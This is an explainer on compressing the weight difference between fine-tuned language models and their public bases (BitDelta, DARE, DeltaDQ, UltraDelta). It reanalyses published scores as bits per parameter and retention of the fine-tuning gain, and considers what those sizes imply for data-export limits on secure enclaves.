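# How few bits separate a fine-tuned model from its public base, and what that means for confidential fine-tunes

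## Base models, fine-tunes and the difference between them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, the billions of numbers (or parameters) that are set during training. Most models in circulation are fine-tunes, which are made by further training a base model that somebody else had already trained at great expense. Lan, Wang and colleagues found in *TensorDex* (2026) that by 2025 fine-tunes made up 99.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository.

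Many base models are public, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Someone who wants a particular fine-tune of a public base can therefore get a similar model for free, and needs only the difference between the two. A full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes (GB). If the difference fits into 1 GB, or even 10 megabytes, then the base plus a small file is the fine-tune for most practical purposes. Engineers have measured this difference for years to save money on storage and hardware. Their results also matter to companies that keep fine-tunes of public bases confidential, because those companies have only the difference to protect.

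### How a fine-tune comes about

To pretrain a base model, the developer starts from random weights and has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. After each batch, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. *DeltaZip* (Yao, Hu and Klimovic, 2023) points out that this takes so much data and computing that only a handful of organisations can do it well. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant.

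Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the base model's training procedure on selected text. The developer collects example answers, such as worked solutions or polite replies to requests, and trains the model to predict their tokens.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and each one gets a score, called the reward. The reward may come from a program that checks the final number in a maths answer, or from a second model trained on people's preferences. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

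Neither method normally alters the model's architecture, so every parameter of the fine-tune has a counterpart at the same position in the base, and one can subtract. The delta is the result:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights, one of a few hundred in a model. If a weight is 0.0312 in the base and 0.0309 in the fine-tune, its entry in the delta is −0.0003. Adding the delta to the base gives the fine-tune, and adding an approximate delta $\hat{\Delta}$ gives an approximate fine-tune, $W_{\text{base}} + \hat{\Delta}$.

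The deltas between fine-tunes and their base tend to be small. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) subtracted Llama-3.1-8B, a public model from Meta, from three models fine-tuned from it. The differences clustered around zero in a narrow bell shape. They then subtracted the same base from three models of the Mistral-7B family, which has an almost identical architecture but was pretrained separately. Those differences were much larger and had less structure. The small deltas therefore come from shared pretraining rather than shared architecture, so a public model with the right architecture but different pretraining is of little use as a base.

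A narrow range makes numbers easier to compress. The usual method is quantization, which lays an evenly spaced grid over the numbers' range and stores only the label of the grid point nearest each number. Two bits per number allow four grid points. Since the grid has to reach the largest values, a few outliers push the points farther apart and make the rounding coarser for all the other numbers. Yao and colleagues compared a weight matrix of Llama-2-7B with the corresponding delta of Vicuna-7B, a chat model made from it, and found that the delta had a smaller range and fewer outliers. Four grid points are therefore closer together when they cover the delta, and the rounding errors are generally smaller.

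### Bits per parameter

Most large models use a 16-bit number format called BF16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the number's scale) and seven hold the mantissa (its digits), which gives two to three significant decimal digits. BF16 accounts for the largest share of model storage on Hugging Face, according to Wang and colleagues.

An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A delta for it takes 2 GB at 2 bits per parameter, or 1 GB at 1 bit.

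There are two common ways to express this. The compression ratio is the size of the full 16-bit model divided by the size of the compressed delta, so the 2 GB file has a ratio of 8x and the 1 GB file a ratio of 16x. Bits per parameter is the size of the compressed delta in bits divided by the number of parameters in the whole model. For a 16-bit model the two are easy to convert:

$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{16}{\text{compression ratio}}$$

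Papers report delta compression in different ways. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes 1/8 where others write 8x. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls its deltas "1-bit", which is true of the entries it compresses but not of the file as a whole. It compresses only the large matrices inside the model's layers and leaves the tables that translate between tokens and numbers at full precision. Those tables make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. The figures can be compared by converting them to bits per parameter, counting everything in the file.

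| Source | Ratio or size as quoted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1/8 | 2.0 |
| Yao and colleagues, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters | 13x | 1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 2-7B | "1-bit"; 1.24 GB against 13.48 GB | 1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 2-70B | "1-bit"; 8.95 GB against 137.95 GB | 1.04 |

All of these methods are lossy, so they restore only an approximation of the fine-tune. Lossless compression restores it exactly but saves far less space. *ZipNN* (2024) reduces the size of a BF16 model by 33 per cent without using any base, which leaves about 10.7 bits per parameter. Lan and colleagues saved only 29 per cent when they losslessly compressed five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, even though they used the variants' pretrained base. Compressing each variant against its most similar relative instead raised the saving to 47 per cent.

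The gap between 8 or 11 bits and 1 or 2 bits exists mostly because a lossless file has to reproduce every weight down to the last mantissa bit, whether or not that bit affects what the model does. A repository needs this exactness, and Hugging Face told Wang and colleagues that lossy compression of stored models was not acceptable. Someone who only wants a model that behaves like the fine-tune doesn't need it. The lossless figures therefore give a loose upper limit on how large a leaked file would have to be. The lossy figures are more informative, provided there is a way to measure how much was lost.

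### Retention

Papers on delta compression usually report test scores before and after. A drop in the score is hard to interpret without a third number, the score of the base, because the base is what remains when the delta is lost altogether. Retention takes it into account:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{compressed score} - \text{base score}}{\text{fine-tune score} - \text{base score}}$$

Suppose (the scores are invented) that a base gets 10 points on a maths test, the fine-tune 90 and the compressed fine-tune 88. The compressed version retains 78 of the 80 points that fine-tuning added, or 97.5 per cent, so the loss is trivial. If the base instead gets 85, the fine-tune 88 and the compressed version 86, the loss is still two points, but only one of the three added points remains. Reporting that a compressed model is "within two points of the original" therefore doesn't show how much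 of the fine-tuning gain it retains.

The formula doesn't work when fine-tuning brought no gain. On an average of general benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' results, Llama 2-7B scores 60.53 and its chat version 59.81, so an empty file, which leaves the base unchanged, would score higher than the fine-tune. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and focus mostly on tests where base models do badly. Li and colleagues report a percentage they label "Drop". The figures in their table match one minus retention, averaged over twelve tests, if the missing base scores for two image tests are counted as zero. Such an average can still hide a large loss on a single test. High retention on maths problems also doesn't show whether other behaviour, such as the fine-tune's habits of refusal, was preserved, unless that was tested too.

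### Rank and adapters

Quantization stores each entry of the delta in fewer bits. Another way to save space is to exploit patterns across entries, which depends on a matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows it has. If every row is a multiple of a single row, the rank is 1, and we need to store only that row and the list of multipliers.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model with 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. If its rank is 16, it is the product of a 4096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4096 matrix, which together have 131,072 entries, or 128 times fewer. Storing each of those entries in 16 bits takes 0.125 bits per parameter of the original matrix. If all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model shrank in the same proportion, the delta would take 125 megabytes.

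A real delta rarely has a rank as low as 16, but we can find the nearest matrix that does. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each multiplied by a singular value that measures its size. Keeping the 16 pieces with the largest singular values gives the best rank-16 approximation, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. The method works well when a few singular values are large and the rest are negligible.

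For ordinary fine-tunes that condition often fails. Liu and colleagues examined a 4096 by 4096 piece of Vicuna's delta and found its content spread over many directions. They also cut the delta of Llama 2-7B Chat down to rank 16 and gave the result GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base scores 13.57 on it and the full fine-tune 22.74; the rank-16 version scored 7.13, which is worse than having no delta at all and amounts to a retention of minus 70 per cent. At rank 128, where the two thin matrices cost one bit per parameter, the score was 17.82 and retention 46 per cent. (Further training of the thin matrices to imitate the fine-tune's outputs lowered both scores.)

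The alternative is to impose a low rank before training begins. The developer adds a small set of parameters, called an adapter, and trains only those while the base stays fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the best-known version, puts a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. Their product is the delta, so nothing needs compressing afterwards. There was still reason to develop delta compression, because adapters don't match full fine-tuning on every task. In the comparisons that Yao and colleagues cite, adapters kept up with full fine-tuning on database queries but fell behind on maths and code. Model makers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, at least in 2024, when Liu and colleagues examined 2,307 public leaderboard models with usable descriptions. Fewer than 20 per cent of those descriptions mentioned LoRA as the only method.

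### Why engineers compress deltas

The work began with companies that rent out access to models. Such a company may offer one popular base and dozens of its fine-tunes, with very uneven traffic among them. Yao and colleagues cite about 1 billion tokens a day for Llama-3.1-70B, about 100 million for each of two well-known fine-tunes, and under 10 million for two others. Giving every fine-tune its own processors leaves expensive hardware idle, while loading full models in and out on demand makes customers wait.

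Compressed deltas get around this, because a layer of the model multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix and the multiplication splits in two:

$$(W_{\text{base}} + \hat{\Delta})\,X = W_{\text{base}}X + \hat{\Delta}X$$

The server keeps one copy of the base in memory, runs requests for many different fine-tunes through it together, and then adds the small second term separately for each fine-tune. Yao and colleagues used this arrangement to handle 2 to 12 times as many requests in a given time as vLLM, a widely used serving program. Li and colleagues fitted sixteen variants of Llama 3.1 8B into 62.87 GB at 2 bits per parameter, on an 80 GB processor that could not hold eight of them uncompressed. Two of Liu's co-authors list Together AI, one of the companies that sell this kind of service, as an affiliation.

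Storage is also a problem for model repositories. Models and datasets on Hugging Face took up 0.28 petabytes in 2023 and more than 76 by the end of 2025, according to Lan and colleagues, and fine-tunes account for 99.1 per cent of the model storage.

The same delta-compression figures matter to the operator of an enclave, a secured computing environment in which outsiders work with confidential weights and from which only approved files leave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which outside evaluators tested a Gemini model in an enclave without seeing its weights. Limits on outgoing data, such as those proposed in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), rely on a model being far larger than the files that legitimately leave, but for a fine-tune of a public base the relevant size may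 be that of the compressed delta.

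## Keeping only the sign of each change

Two earlier methods, GPT-Zip and DeltaZip, stored delta entries at 2 bits or more, according to *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025). Liu and colleagues reduced this to one bit with BitDelta (NeurIPS 2024). That bit records only whether a weight rose or fell during fine-tuning. BitDelta keeps a single number per matrix to represent the sizes of the changes.

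### The best single scale

BitDelta replaces each delta matrix by its signs times a scale $\alpha$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \alpha \cdot \text{Sign}(\Delta)$$

The sign is +1 for a weight that rose and −1 for a weight that fell. A weight that didn't change also gets −1, since one bit can store only two values.

The approximate entry always points the same way as the true one, so the error at each position is the difference between the true size $|\Delta_{ij}|$ and $\alpha$. Over the $N$ entries of the matrix, the squared error is

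$$E(\alpha) = \sum_{ij} (|\Delta_{ij}| - \alpha)^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $-2\sum_{ij}(|\Delta_{ij}| - \alpha)$, which is zero when $\alpha$ equals the average of the sizes:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{ij} |\Delta_{ij}|$$

Putting this value back into $E$ leaves an error of $\sum_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2 - N\alpha^2$.

Take a 2 by 2 delta, with entries in thousandths:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.1 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

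The sizes average 0.3, so every entry becomes plus or minus 0.3. The largest change shrinks by half and the smallest triples. The squared errors are 0, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.14. The squares of the original entries add up to 0.50, so the approximation misses 28 per cent of the delta's squared size. A scale of 0.2 or 0.4 would raise the total squared error to 0.18.

For a large matrix the missing share depends on how the entries are distributed. If they follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80$\sigma$. The missing share is then

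$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.36$$

*Generative Decompression* (Khosravirad, Alkhateeb and van de Voorde, 2026) gives the same two values for the best one-bit storage of normally distributed numbers. The share lost is larger when a few entries are much larger than the rest. It is 50 per cent for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve. If only one weight in a hundred changed, and all the changes were the same size, it is 99 per cent. Storing signs plus a scale therefore suits a delta in which nearly every weight changed by a similar amount.

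### Tuning the scales on ordinary text

Losing a third of the delta's squared size sounds ruinous, but error in the weights is a poor guide to error in the model's behaviour. BitDelta's second step therefore adjusts the scales by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Liu and colleagues freeze the base weights and the signs, and change only the scales, so as to minimise

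$$\mathbb{E}_x \left[ \, \lVert Z_{\text{fine}}(x) - Z_{\text{compressed}}(x; \alpha) \rVert^2 \, \right]$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text and $Z$ stands for the logits, the raw scores a model assigns to every possible next token.

Training adjusts only one scale per matrix, a few hundred numbers in all, which take up about a kilobyte. It uses 800 samples of 128 tokens each, about 100,000 tokens in total, from C4, a public collection of web pages. It runs for 200 steps, which takes about ten minutes on six processors for a 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues say that the choice of text matters little, because the aim is to match the fine-tune's outputs on whatever text is used. Compressing a fine-tune this way requires its weights and the base's weights, but none of the data used in the fine-tuning.

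The tuning is small but greatly improves retention. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the compressed Llama 2-7B Chat scored 41.10 before tuning and 44.95 after it. The base scored 38.96 and the fine-tune 45.32, so retention rose from 34 to 94 per cent. On the word problems of GSM8K, it rose from 51 to 73 per cent. Liu and colleagues write that the untuned version already retains most of the fine-tuned models' performance, which is fair for raw scores but overstates how much of the gain from fine-tuning it keeps. For Llama 2-70B Chat, the untuned version scored 41.63 on TruthfulQA, below the base's 44.82, and tuning raised it to 51.37.

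### How much of the gain survived

The published scores are enough to calculate retention wherever the fine-tune clearly beat its base. All the compressed models scored here use tuned scales.

| Fine-tune | Test | Base | Fine-tune | Compressed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 44.95 | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | GSM8K | 13.57 | 22.74 | 20.24 | 73% |
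| Llama 2-13B Chat | GSM8K | 22.74 | 33.13 | 31.92 | 88% |
| Llama 2-70B Chat | TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 52.77 | 51.37 | 82% |
| WizardLM-13B v1.2 | GSM8K | 22.74 | 42.38 | 41.62 | 96% |
| Dolphin 2.2.1 | GSM8K | 37.76 | 54.28 | 52.84 | 91% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | GSM8K | 37.76 | 68.84 | 57.70 | 64% |

A file of 1 to 2 bits per parameter preserved most of the gain in every row, though seldom all of it. The percentages are rough where the gain is small. The 2.5 points that Llama 2-7B Chat lost correspond to 33 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K.

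OpenChat 3.5 gained the most from fine-tuning and kept the smallest share of that gain. Liu and colleagues write in their summary that tuning brings TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores to within one or two points of the fine-tuned model's, but OpenChat, which appears only in their appendix, lost 11 points on GSM8K. This loss may have been an early sign of what Li and colleagues later found, that BitDelta lost more than half of the gain from fine-tuning in heavily trained models.

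On GSM8K, six of the seventeen Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tunes in the appendix scored below their own base, including Llama 2-70B Chat, Mistral-7B Instruct and Zephyr-7B. These models had no GSM8K gain for compression to retain, but their scores can still show whether the compressed model behaves like the fine-tune. Xwin-LM-70B, a chat model, scored 40.33 where its base scored 52.69. Its compressed version scored 50.64 before the scales were tuned, which looks like an improvement. After tuning it scored 40.18, so the tuned scales had reproduced the fine-tune's weakness.

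Some of the published scores are almost certainly the result of a copying mistake. On six of the seven tests in the appendix that don't involve a grader, the scores for a 13-billion-parameter long-context Vicuna model are identical to those of its 7-billion-parameter counterpart, for both the original model and the tuned compressed version.

The evidence for open-ended conversation comes from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Llama 2-7B Chat's score fell from 6.56 to 6.47 under compression. Liu and colleagues give no MT-Bench scores for the base models, so it is unknown how much of the gain from fine-tuning was retained, but they show one answer in full. Asked for a casual slogan of fewer than ten words, the compressed Zephyr-7B wrote a stiff sentence well over the limit without tuning and a catchy one of ten words with it. None of their eight tests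 measures whether a model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse. They warn that lossy compression may remove some of that training, and call for ways to detect this.

### What the scale does, and what more bits add

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, tested which parts of the method are necessary. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored it on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They first varied the scale. Scores were close to their best when the scale equaled the average size of the changes and dropped steeply as it moved away from that average.

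Then they kept the signs but gave every entry a random size, drawn from a distribution with the right average. This makes the error in the weights larger than a single scale does, but performance stayed level with BitDelta's.

A first-order estimate of the damage helps to explain both results. The training loss measures how badly a model does on given text. A small error in one weight changes the loss by roughly that error times the loss's gradient (its rate of change) at that weight, and the total is the sum over all weights:

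$$\Delta L \approx \sum_{ij} (\alpha - |\Delta_{ij}|) \cdot \text{Sign}(\Delta_{ij}) \cdot g_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient, which Tang and colleagues average over several points between the original and the compressed weights. When $\alpha$ is the average size, the terms in the first bracket sum to zero: some changes are too large, others too small. To the extent that these errors are unrelated to the gradients, their effects cancel across billions of weights. With a wrong scale, the errors lean the same way everywhere and have no reason to cancel. Tang and colleagues don't claim that the cancellation is complete. On GSM8K their estimate for BitDelta came out above zero, in line with the drop in its score.

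Individual signs also matter less than BitDelta's design suggests. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly chosen entries and enlarged the remaining entries to compensate. The model stayed competitive with the original as long as the reversed entries didn't count for too much. They conclude that the changes matter collectively and that the direction of any one change matters little.

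If the individual sizes matter so little, storing them more precisely shouldn't help much. Liu and colleagues tested this by applying BitDelta repeatedly. After the first round, they treated the compressed model as a new base, took the signs of what was still missing, and gave these signs a scale of their own. In the 2 by 2 example, the first round leaves

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

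The average size is now 0.15, and a second set of signs with this scale cuts the missing share from 28 to 10 per cent. For a bell-shaped delta with untuned scales, the same step cuts it from 36 to about 13 per cent. However, adding sets of signs barely changed the scores. Vicuna-7B scored 49.97 on TruthfulQA with one set, 49.69 with two and 50.15 with eight, while the uncompressed model scored 50.36. The base scored 38.96, so one set retained 97 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning and eight sets retained 98 per cent.

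Tang and colleagues added bits in another way and saw a bigger effect. They sorted the changes by size into blocks, then replaced the size of each change with its block's average and kept its sign. Performance rose markedly with the number of blocks, and at what they count as 4 bits, the compressed models scored higher than the uncompressed fine-tunes on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They count bits as the logarithm of the number of blocks, so 4 bits means 16 blocks. This count gives zero bits for plain BitDelta, so it seems to omit the sign. With the sign included, 16 blocks would take 5 bits per entry. A compressed copy can't contain more of the fine-tune than the fine-tune itself does, so either the extra points are scatter in the scores or the fine-tune wasn't the best possible model for these tests.

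The two results are easier to reconcile given their different starting points. Liu and colleagues began with scales already tuned by distillation, so there was little left to recover. The formula in Tang and colleagues' analysis uses the plain average, which also left much to improve in Liu's untuned models. On this reading, the most efficient repair is to tune a few hundred scales, and extra bits are mostly useful when the scales haven't been tuned.

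### A scale for every row or column

With one scale per matrix, every row gets the same size of change, even if some rows changed more than others. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov's December 2025 workshop paper, *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, keeps the one-bit signs but stores a separate scale for each row or each column. In the 2 by 2 example, the best row scales are 0.2 and 0.4, which cut the missing share from 28 to 20 per cent. Column scales of 0.25 and 0.35 would cut it only to 26 per cent.

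Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov make this choice layer by layer. They run 50 samples of C4 text through the models, train a row version and a column version of each layer to reproduce the fine-tuned layer's outputs, and keep whichever has the smaller error on held-out samples. They then tune all the scales together on another 150 samples. The additional scales take up almost no space. A 4096 by 4096 matrix needs 4,096 of them at 16 bits each, which adds 0.004 bits per entry.

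For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting file takes 2.98 GB, and the single-scale version takes 2.97 GB. Both use about 3 bits for each of the model's 8 billion parameters. At one bit per parameter, the file would take about 1 GB.

The missing 2 GB are the token tables, which this method, like BitDelta, leaves uncompressed. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and represents each by 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. It has one such table for reading tokens and another for predicting them. At 2 bytes per number, the two tables take

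$$2 \times 128{,}256 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.10 \text{ GB}$$

The matrices inside the layers have 6.98 billion entries, which take up 0.87 GB at one bit each. Adding the 16-bit numbers brings the total to 2.97 GB, which matches the size of the single-scale file to the nearest megabyte. The 16-bit numbers therefore make up more than two thirds of this "one-bit" file.

The same arithmetic works for the other models that the two groups compressed with a single scale per matrix. Sizes are in GB.

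| Model | Signs | Token tables | Sum | Size as quoted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2-70B | 8.56 | 1.05 | 9.60 | 8.95 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 2.10 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 3.0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.70 | 2.06 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.65 | 3.11 | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.6 |

The two Llama 2 rows are inconsistent with the quoted sizes by about 7 per cent. A binary gigabyte (1.07 billion bytes) is larger than a decimal one by the same proportion, so Liu and colleagues seem to have measured the compressed files in binary gigabytes and the full models in decimal ones. In consistent units, their Llama 2-7B delta is about 10.1 times smaller than the model, instead of 10.87 times, and uses 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 1.5.

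Llama 2 had a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens. Newer models have several times as many, so in a small model the embedding tables take up more space than everything else.

Storing the changes to the tables as signs too would shrink the Llama-3.1 delta from 3 GB to 1 GB, of which the tables would take 0.13 GB. Liu and colleagues leave this for later work because fine-tunes don't always have the same vocabulary as their base, and neither group tested how it would affect the scores. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov also write that their method doesn't modify embeddings, which could mean that the tables in their file are the base's own. If so, anyone with the public base already has them, and only the other 0.87 GB would need to be sent. For judging what could leave a secure facility, 1 GB is a more prudent figure than 3 GB.

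### Tests that fine-tuning hardly moves

Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov evaluated their files on five tests of common sense and basic science: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.26 uncompressed, 69.95 with one scale per matrix and 70.23 with a scale per row or column. Because both compressed versions scored higher than the model they were meant to approximate, the base model's score would be a useful comparison, but it is missing.

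Two unrelated papers report scores for the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same five tests. It averages 69.40 in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) and 69.26 in *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025). The base and the fine-tune therefore score practically the same, so there is no gain to retain. The results show that the signs and scales didn't damage what the base could already do, but they don't show how much of the fine-tuning survived.

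These results also don't establish that row and column scales are better than a single scale. They score 0.28 points higher for Llama and 0.66 higher for Qwen3-14B, but 0.06 lower for Phi-4-reasoning. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov also trained the row and column scales for five passes over the text and the single scales for only one, reasoning that the larger set needs more steps to settle. Phi-4-reasoning is especially hard to judge because its makers fine-tuned it to work through hard problems step by step, and none of the five tests requires that.

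GSM8K would have been more informative, but Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov give no GSM8K scores for their compressed models. The base model scores 49.28 in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs*, while the Instruct version scores 82.8 in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) and 84.5 in Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The prompts may have differed between these measurements, but that matters little when the gap is more than 30 points.

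## Discarding most of the changes

Sign-only compression uses one bit for every entry of the delta, so making the file smaller requires leaving entries out. Pruning does this by setting most of the delta to zero, which returns those weights to their base values, and keeping only the remaining entries.

Magnitude pruning discards the smallest changes and keeps, say, the largest 5 per cent. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced another method, DARE, to help merge several fine-tunes into one model. DARE drops each change at random with probability $p$, regardless of its size, and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.95$, about one change in twenty remains, and it becomes twenty times as large.

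### Why dropping entries at random works

Under DARE, an entry $\delta$ turns into 0 with probability $p$ and into $\delta/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$. Its average over all the possible random choices is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\delta}] = p \cdot 0 + (1-p) \cdot \frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta$$

Each number that a layer passes on is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so the delta contributes $\sum_j \delta_j x_j$, where the $x_j$ are the inputs. Since every entry keeps its average, so does the sum. Any single random choice misses that average, however. The average of $\hat{\delta}^2$ is $\delta^2/(1-p)$, and subtracting $\delta^2$ gives the variance of one entry. For the whole sum it is

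$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_j \hat{\delta}_j x_j\Big) = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_j \delta_j^2 x_j^2$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1 when half the entries are dropped, 9 at 90 per cent, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Near the top of this range, halving the number of entries kept roughly doubles the variance, and at some point the noise overwhelms the delta.

Where that point lies depends on how the terms add up. Suppose a row has 4,096 terms of equal size. If they all have the same sign, then at 95 per cent pruning the standard deviation of the noise is only 7 per cent of the sum. If their signs are random, they largely cancel, and the noise is more than four times as large as the sum. Random pruning therefore relies on terms that mostly have the same sign, which training tends to produce. One step of plain gradient descent on one example changes each weight in a row in proportion to its input,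 so $\delta_j x_j$ is proportional to $x_j^2$ and has the same sign along the entire row. After thousands of steps on different examples, the signs agree only partly. The noise also grows with the delta, which is one reason to expect trouble with the large deltas that long fine-tuning produces.

Magnitude pruning produces far less error in the weights than DARE. In a bell-shaped delta, the largest 5 per cent of entries hold 28 per cent of the squared size, so keeping only those entries gives a squared error of 72 per cent of the delta's squared size. DARE's expected squared error at the same rate is 19 times the delta's squared size. But magnitude pruning's errors all shrink the delta, because it drops entries without compensating for them. The entries it keeps add up to only 15 per cent of the total size of the changes. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they moved BitDelta's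 scale away from the average size of the changes.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeltaDQ*, tested both methods on WizardMath, a family of maths models fine-tuned from Llama 2. These are their GSM8K scores:

| Entries dropped | $p/(1-p)$ | 7B, magnitude | 7B, DARE | 70B, magnitude | 70B, DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.49 | 55.49 | 81.80 | 81.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 52.00 | 53.67 | 74.29 | 80.89 |
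| 87.5% | 7 | 32.37 | 50.11 | 30.47 | 80.28 |
| 93.8% | 15 | 15.84 | 48.59 | 38.43 | 81.12 |
| 96.9% | 31 | 2.27 | 46.09 | – | – |
| 98.4% | 63 | 0.30 | 29.94 | – | – |
| 99.2% | 127 | 0.00 | 1.81 | 0.98 | 79.07 |
| 99.6% | 255 | – | – | 0.07 | 71.72 |
| 99.8% | 511 | – | – | 0.00 | 37.45 |

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the Llama 2 bases scored 13.57 and 52.69. Magnitude pruning soon scores below the bases, which makes the pruned delta worse than no delta. With DARE, the 70-billion-parameter model still has about 91 per cent of its gain when it keeps only one delta entry in 128, while the 7-billion-parameter model has collapsed. Jiang and colleagues also observe that larger models are generally easier to compress. Longer rows explain part of this, since noise averages out better over more terms. They don't explain all of it, because the larger model's rows are mostly only twice as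 long, yet it withstood at least four times as much variance.

### Pruning combined with 4-bit values

DARE stores the changes it keeps at 16 bits each. DeltaDQ and a later method, UltraDelta, also quantize the remaining changes, usually to 4 bits, which allows sixteen possible values.

DeltaDQ also changes the draw. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the terms of a sum $\sum_j \delta_j x_j$ differ little from one another and fall within a narrow range. They therefore split each row into groups and drop the same number of entries from every group. For a group of $n$ terms $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with average $\bar{t}$, the variance is then

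$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1} \sum_j (t_j - \bar{t})^2$$

With grouping, the error depends only on how far the terms lie from their average, whereas with independent draws it depends on their squares. If the terms were all equal, it wouldn't matter which ones were kept. Real terms are less uniform, and the improvement is modest. With seven eighths of the entries removed, WizardMath-7B scored 52.69 with grouping and 50.11 with DARE. Quantizing the remaining entries to 4 bits left the grouping score unchanged.

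*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents UltraDelta, which needs no data for tuning. It first rounds the delta to sixteen values, then prunes at random among the entries that share a value. It prunes fewer entries from layers whose changes vary more. Finally, it multiplies the remaining entries by $\gamma/(1-p)$ instead of $1/(1-p)$, with $\gamma$ usually between 0.5 and 1. For example, a $\gamma$ of 0.7 halves the variance but also shrinks the delta's average contribution by 30 per cent. UltraDelta uses a smaller $\gamma$ for deltas whose singular values have a larger sum, a rule of thumb that Wang, Ye and colleagues don't claim is optimal.

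They tested it on three kinds of fine-tune from the Llama 2 period: WizardMath, the programming model WizardCoder, and Llama 2 Chat. All methods in the table drop 95 per cent of the entries for models with 7 billion parameters and 97 per cent for those with 13 billion.

| Fine-tune | Test | Uncompressed | Magnitude | DARE | UltraDelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | GSM8K | 41.55 | 23.65 | 36.62 | 38.76 |
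| WizardCoder-7B | HumanEval | 49.40 | 45.70 | 46.20 | 51.80 |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 45.17 | 40.02 | 33.54 | 46.14 |
| Average, 7B | | 45.37 | 36.46 | 38.79 | 45.57 |
| WizardMath-13B | GSM8K | 47.31 | 3.11 | 46.70 | 48.45 |
| WizardCoder-13B | HumanEval | 58.50 | 47.60 | 53.90 | 59.10 |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 47.00 | 38.25 | 36.29 | 48.59 |
| Average, 13B | | 50.94 | 29.65 | 45.63 | 52.05 |

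DARE did badly on TruthfulQA, where magnitude pruning beat it at both sizes. DARE scored 33.54, well below the 38.96 that Liu and colleagues measured for the base. UltraDelta may have avoided this loss because its rescaling factor is smaller, but the only breakdown by component is for an image-recognition model. On that model, DARE at 97 per cent pruning already scored 89.7, against 91.0 for the uncompressed fine-tunes. Rounding to 4 bits and pruning by value did not change the score, uneven pruning across layers added 0.6 points, and the rescaling added another 0.4.

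### Compressed models that beat their originals

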